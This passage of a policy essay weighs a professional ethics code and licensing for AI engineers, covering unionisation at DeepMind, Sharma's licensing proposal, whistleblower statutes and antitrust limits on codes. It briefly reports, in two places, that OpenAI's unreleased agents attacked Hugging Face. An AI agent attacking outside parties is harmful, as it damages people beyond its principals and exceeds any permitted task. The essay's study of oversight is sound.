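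The union campaign at Google DeepMind is stronger evidence, because its supporters want enforceable terms. According to Steinhorn, much of the impetus came from concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. Opposition to military work grew in spring 2026, after Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against that deal. In May 2026, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. The workers also wanted an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. A professional code could include both.

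The union said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted for the bid. But these members had already joined, and Nolan noted that there had been no vote of employees in general. The membership at stake was about 1,000 people in her account and 1,200 in Steinhorn's.

Later that month, the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks left staff dissatisfied. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, reports that on 12 November the unions applied to the government body that settles recognition disputes, asking it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. By December, organisers hoped that more than half the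 office would vote.

A large vote in favour would show that many engineers want protection when they refuse work, but not that they want a body that can discipline them. A union defends its members when an employer accuses them of misconduct, while an ethics body investigates its members and may publish a finding against them. A right to refuse work in a union agreement lets engineers act on their own consciences, but under a professional code a panel could ask whether an engineer's reasons were honest and reasonable.

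Resignations are better evidence that people will make personal sacrifices. Several Google employees resigned in 2018 over Project Maven, a military contract that the company abandoned after thousands of staff signed a petition. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the union campaign, resigned because she thought the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She also disclosed a contract that barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend those terms.

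The best way to test whether engineers would join is to offer them a specific agreement. It would let an outside panel read their work records after a complaint, require them to answer the panel's questions, and allow the panel to publish their names if it found that they had lied. Some of the 1,171 people who signed the statement would presumably accept, and the number who did would be much better evidence of willingness than another letter.

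### What AI developers would gain

Public trust is the most obvious benefit for a company. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,202 British adults for BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), and 82% thought people in AI roles with a high impact on others' lives should have to be chartered or registered professionals. Three-quarters said they would trust an IT professional more for being on a register and following a code, though only 21% said "a lot more". These answers don't show that anyone would pay more for a model or switch to a different chatbot. A company might get most of the benefit by announcing that it had joined, even if the body never disciplined anyone.

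Recruitment may matter more. If Steinhorn is right that DeepMind worries about losing researchers, an independent body that heard their concerns could help keep some of them. It could also help a company recruit candidates who distrust its promises. But companies would have this reason to join only while engineers are scarce and enough of them care about having such a body, and even then raising their pay might be cheaper.

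An insurer could charge a company less if the people who signed its safety reports answered to an outside body. The insurer would want evidence that this reduced losses, and nobody has such evidence even for ICMA's code. Insurance is therefore more likely to support an established code than to get one started.

Government purchasing could provide a reason to join from the start. BCS wants professional registration to be a condition of winning digital contracts in the British public sector. If it were, companies would know that staying out meant losing those contracts.

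Governments can also use their purchasing power to punish refusal. Anthropic refused a military deal like Google's, and by Nolan's account the Pentagon responded by ordering the armed forces and defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court to challenge its designation as a "supply chain risk". A government that punishes a company for refusing a deal is unlikely to want a supplier whose engineers each have a right to refuse work.

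Companies might also join to avoid a stricter law. Dutch banks were already setting up their own disciplinary system when they asked parliament to make it compulsory, and they kept a good deal of control over it. AI developers could reasonably prefer a code they had helped to write to a licensing board set up without them. Strümke and colleagues warn that large technology companies could "support" the organisations that publish codes and influence what the codes contain. Such a code might forbid only things the companies didn't want to do.

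### Why AI developers might refuse

AI companies would object to any code with real investigations because they would have to reveal secrets. Even an examiner who read the records only on company premises would learn details of models that rivals and foreign governments would like to copy. The company would also have no control over what the panel concluded.

Companies would probably object more strongly to divided loyalty. An AI developer that has promised to let a customer use its models for any lawful purpose can't easily let each engineer decide which purposes are acceptable. According to Steinhorn, Google DeepMind's legal argument in response to its own staff is that employees may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The company might make the same argument against an ethics body that claimed authority over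 projects.

Companies would find a rule requiring honesty less threatening than a right for engineers to refuse work. Executives need accurate test results even when they plan to release a model regardless of them, so an engineer who hides a failure cheats the company as well as the public. A company could accept the honesty rule without the right to refuse, but it would still have to accept that the panel enforcing the code might ask what its executives knew.

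The third objection is delay, over which companies face their own version of the social dilemma. If one company gave its testers the right to demand another month of testing, its rivals would have an extra month to attract its customers. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and its signatories included some of the executives who decide whether to slow down.

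Some companies already say they will accept delays. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. In both cases, though, the company decides when to wait. Agreeing to an outside body's rules that could force a delay would be a much larger commitment.

If the code applied only to public releases, companies could also comply by keeping their most powerful models for internal use. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated doing this, and the same Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been publicly released. A company that joined should therefore have to apply the rules to important internal uses too.

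### Who could move first

Asking engineers to join one at a time would recreate the dilemma, because the first to join would take on duties that their possible replacements did not have. A conditional pledge would partly avoid this problem. For example, each engineer could promise to join once 80% of the people doing similar work at the company had made the same promise. Nobody would be bound alone, and an administrator could keep the names secret until the pledge reached its target. A group that joined together would also find it easier to refuse together, which would probably be more effective than refusing individually.

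Executives could move sooner, since they have less reason to fear their managers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed the July statement that he wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved. He was writing about the pace of research, but his idea could also apply to professional discipline. If a few chief scientists agreed to answer personally for the accuracy of their companies' safety reports, junior engineers would have less reason to suspect that the code was a way to blame them.

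One company could also require the people who sign its safety reports to belong to an ethics body. Far fewer engineers would then have to join, because a nonmember could not sign in place of a member who refused. If ten members were eligible and each had a 2% chance of signing a false report, the company would still find someone willing to sign one 18% of the time, but it would no longer matter whether 96% of all engineers had joined.

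A company could drop its own requirement for a member's signature as soon as a member refused to sign. A large customer could prevent that by putting the requirement in a contract, so that the company would have to find a member willing to sign or lose the contract. BCS's proposal would apply first to the lead and senior technologists who deliver public contracts, which is close to the group a signature rule would need to cover. A government department could start with a single purchase, without waiting for engineers to organise or for rival companies to agree.

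## What the law could add and what it forbids

A government contract can require a member's signature only on work that the government buys. A licensing law could cover everyone who builds commercial AI, including engineers who would never join an ethics body voluntarily. The most detailed case for such a law is *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, in which Sharma proposes licensing individual engineers.

### Sharma's proposal

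Sharma begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools within months to diagnose patients or predict how the disease would spread. They built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. A review of 62 diagnostic and prognostic models found none fit for clinical use, but hospitals were already using similar tools. She blames engineers who didn't know how to build better systems, or whose employers told them not to.

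She wants Congress to create a federal licensing board and bar unlicensed people from building commercial AI products. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering, since it isn't obvious whether someone who only compiles training data should need a licence. Engineers would write and update detailed technical and ethical standards. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards, and penalties would range from extra training to loss of the licence.

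Courts would also judge engineers by a professional standard of care. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless. An American appeals court did so in 1932, when it held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have warned of a storm, though few other owners supplied them. In a malpractice case, the court mostly defers to what competent members of the profession do. Sharma thinks this would protect careful engineers from juries that don't understand the technology. People harmed by a careless engineer's work could still sue, even if they had never dealt with the engineer. She expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to push engineers into risky work.

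The professional standard is the least convincing part of the proposal. Only a few companies train the largest models, so those companies largely determine what their engineers customarily do. If all of them spent three days on a safety test that needed a month, three days could become the standard, and a jury could no longer call it careless. To prevent this, the profession's written standards would have to be stricter than current practice. Sharma also expects courts to refuse the protection of a professional standard to an occupation without mandatory licences, so a voluntary association probably couldn't get it for its members.

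The power to demand evidence would be more useful. State licensing boards can usually require people to hand over documents and testify. A private ethics body would probably have to dismiss the case of the missing safety test, but a board with that power could get the test log and both versions of the report.

### Objections to licensing

One objection is that licensing would slow useful research. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, an earlier and shorter version of her argument, Sharma (2023) accepts that bad rules could hold back better cancer treatment and other benefits. She replies that engineers can update their own standards faster than a legislature can update a law. Engineers could also keep their licences when they left to start a competitor, whereas licensing companies would favour existing ones.

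She would exempt research labs and open-source projects from licensing because they aren't building products for the public. This would protect academics but could leave a large gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them, so a law with this exemption might not have covered the people who trained them. The failed licence for software engineers exempted company employees instead, and it also missed most of the people it needed to cover.

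Licensing boards can also keep out competitors. Sharma concedes that doctors have used them this way, and that cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She proposes giving the board equal numbers of practising and non-practising members, and relying on antitrust enforcement. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld federal antitrust action against North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practising dentists and had driven cheaper teeth-whitening services out of the market.

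Professions are often lenient with their own members. Sharma says state medical boards are short of money and staff, and cites a complaint that professional discipline is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". She would fund the board properly, make its process more open, and perhaps give enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. These changes are sensible, but the Dutch bankers' oath was also compulsory, and its enforcers still saw few cases that the banks wanted to hide.

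The hardest objection is that engineers haven't agreed on what good practice is. For this reason, Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI. Sharma answers that professions start with crude rules against the worst practices, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing why they work. Her example of a good standard is the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to write. ChatGPT didn't exist six years ago, so a manual for AI engineers could go out of date as quickly as a licensing exam.

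Congress has mostly been considering rules for companies. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a senior Senate Democrat published a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. As reported, none of these proposals would require engineers to hold a licence.

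### When a code protects someone from dismissal

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can fire them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An engineer who refuses an order because of a professional code is therefore protected from being fired only if a court accepts the code as a legal reason for refusing.

The leading case is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). Grace Pierce was the only medical doctor on a team developing a liquid drug for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected was harmful. The team agreed the formula was unsuitable for American use, but then decided to continue with it, apparently because the marketing division wanted it to. An alternative with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Pierce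 objected that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

The court ruled that an employer may not fire someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy". It said a professional code can sometimes express such a policy, but not if the code serves only the profession's interests. It also distinguished a recognised code from an employee's personal morals.

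Pierce still lost. The court found the oath's promise to do no harm too general to forbid this work, since the company couldn't test the drug on people without government approval. She had also acknowledged that the safety of saccharin was debatable and that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. The court warned of "chaos" if one researcher's conscience could decide whether a project continued. The dissenting judge, Morris Pashman, agreed with the new rule but thought she deserved a trial. He said she could have used four medical codes that were more detailed than the oath, including the Declaration of Helsinki on research with human subjects.

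This weakens the case of an engineer who refuses to train a model because it might be dangerous. Colleagues would probably disagree about the danger, and a duty to put the public first is about as general as the oath. An engineer who refused to delete a failed test would have a much better case. To explain why professionals need protection, the court quoted an example of an engineer whose employer threatens to fire him "unless he falsifies his data or conclusions".

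Later New Jersey cases support a similar distinction. In 1982 appeals judges in the New Jersey Superior Court let a pharmacist sue the supermarket that had fired him after he stopped it from closing its pharmacy on a public holiday. He relied on his professional code and on a state regulation that required the pharmacy to stay open. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation*, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for an employee who had objected to the sale in Japan of petrol containing at least 5% benzene. It applied a state whistleblower law that built on *Pierce*.

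A nurse named Hitesman lost a case under the same law in 2014. He had cited the American Nurses Association's code in a complaint about care at a nursing home. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Upholds Appellate Division's Decision To Toss Whistleblower Suit*, an appeals court found that the code applied to him and not to the facility. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that he had no claim, because a complaint about patient care had to rest on a law or code "that governs the employer". An ethics body for engineers might therefore protect its members better if their companies also adopted its code.

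These rulings bind only New Jersey's courts, and the law differs in other states. *Pierce* cites a 1977 Alabama case in which an employee had no claim even though she said she was fired for refusing to falsify medical records. California, where several AI developers have their headquarters, allows such claims but requires the public policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. In 1998 its supreme court let a quality inspector sue an aircraft parts maker that had dismissed him after he objected to shipping parts that had failed inspection. Federal aviation safety regulations supplied the policy. A machine learning engineer in California would also need to cite a law, and a private code would at best support the argument.

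### What whistleblower laws add

Whistleblower laws protect people who report a problem, and some also protect people who refuse to take part in it. Traditionally, they cover reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that such laws did little for the AI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal. Newer rules and proposals are more specific to AI.

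| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
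| EU whistleblower directive, as extended to the AI Act | Due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |

SB 53 lets protected employees report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and a contract can't remove that right. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report. But the act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most engineers also fall outside the protected group, because assessing these risks isn't their job.

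The federal bill would cover many more people, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if Congress didn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Congress could also weaken California's protections before replacing them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survived.

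An employee who wins under one of these laws can get a court to act against the employer, which an ethics body can't do. The laws can also make retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it didn't fire her over her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. Under the EU directive, once an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

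SB 53 could also help in the case of the missing safety test. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. If the doctored report led to such a statement, the colleague who noticed could report a breach of the law. California's general whistleblower statute would protect that colleague even if they worked outside the safety team, as well as employees who refuse to take part in illegal conduct. If the report stayed inside the company, or the test had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, the colleague might have no breach of the law to report, but a professional code could still forbid the deletion.

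A legislature could also protect employees who send company documents to a private ethics body by adding that body to the list of places where they may report. Britain already protects workers who take certain concerns to the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, although the council has legal powers that a voluntary association would lack.

### Why a code can be an illegal agreement

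The law also limits what a profession may put in its code. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Members of a profession often compete for the same work, and each accepts the code on the understanding that the others will follow it. If a rule bars them from competing in some way, a court can treat it like any other agreement among rivals.

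In a case that ended in 1954, the American Society of Civil Engineers expelled or suspended some 14 members for violating its code by bidding on price for a South Carolina highway contract (ASCE, 2007). The Justice Department later argued that the society was inducing anticompetitive agreements by requiring members to follow the code. Enforcement makes a code more effective but also legally riskier, because a rule restrains trade more when members follow it.

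NSPE, the professional engineers' society, had a similar rule. Its code forbade members to give a client any price information that would allow a comparison until the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. NSPE argued in court that competition on price would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

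The court thought it was irrelevant whether cheap engineering was dangerous, so it didn't decide the question. Under what lawyers call the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress decides whether the public would be better off with less competition. The court noted that an individual engineer could still decline to discuss a price until he understood the job, but engineers couldn't make an agreement that bound them all to do so.

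Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, but doubted that the reasoning left professions enough room to set their own rules, noting that standards of minimum competence can also reduce the number of people who enter a profession. The ruling has still lasted. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) explains that the society deleted its ban on competitive bidding, and that the Supreme Court relied on the case again in 2021 when it struck down limits on education-related payments to college athletes.

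The Supreme Court was more favorable to professional codes in a later case, decided in 1999. A California dental association had restricted its members' advertising under a rule against false or misleading claims, and the FTC thought the restrictions suppressed competition. The court sent the case back for closer study, partly because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims and a rule against misleading ones might help them choose. The association eventually won.

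### Two possible rules for engineers

A rule forbidding members to falsify safety results would probably be lawful. It wouldn't limit what a company may build, what it may charge or how quickly it may release a model. It would arguably help competition, as the dentists' rule against misleading claims might have done, because customers can compare models better when the test results are true.

The ethics body could still get into legal trouble over how it enforced the rule. If it published a finding and let each company decide whether to hire the engineer, it would be acting much as ICMA does with city managers. An agreement among the companies never to hire anyone on a shared list would be much riskier, because they compete for the same engineers. The body should also be careful in defining which tests a report must include. Requiring a test that only the largest companies could afford might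 keep out smaller competitors, even if no one intended that.

If the code barred members from working on models above a set capability, and the rule succeeded, customers would get less capable models than competition would have produced. The obvious defence is that more capable models are dangerous, but the Supreme Court refused to consider this kind of defence from NSPE. The rule would be especially risky legally if rival companies also adopted the code, which the New Jersey nursing case might encourage them to do.

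The engineers could try to distinguish their case from one in 1990, when the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. The engineers wouldn't be asking for more money. The lawyers were also self-employed, whereas employees who act through a union have some protection from antitrust law. It is unclear whether that protection would cover a dispute about how capable a model should be.

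An individual right to refuse unsafe work, or a duty to object to it in writing, would carry less legal risk than a capability limit, largely because neither would guarantee that a project stopped. Engineers may also ask the government to impose a capability limit on everyone, because antitrust law generally doesn't punish people for seeking legislation. A statutory limit wouldn't depend on an agreement among competitors.

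### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

Subscribers to AI services have already sued over something close to a capability rule. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that four subscribers filed the suit in a federal court in California on 18 September and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They point to an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September, calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to progress more slowly makes their subscriptions less valuable.

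The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to a longer version of the story by Huamani (2026). They also cite the July statement by AI employees as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. That should worry anyone drafting a code for those employees. But the statement asked for government action, and leaders who publicly endorse an idea haven't necessarily promised each other anything. The plaintiffs would have to prove that an agreement existed, which would be much easier if the companies had all signed a code with a capability limit.

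Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. Senators had already tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration suspected that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors, as the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates.

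In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of them also opposed a formal exemption. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the NSPE case might prevent officials from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. But many wanted clearer guidance, and one suggested that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller similarly thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

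An ethics body could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before adopting a code. In these letters, the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The founders could submit the honesty rule, the procedure for publishing findings and the protection for individual refusals. A favourable letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing, but it would give companies one less reason to stay out.
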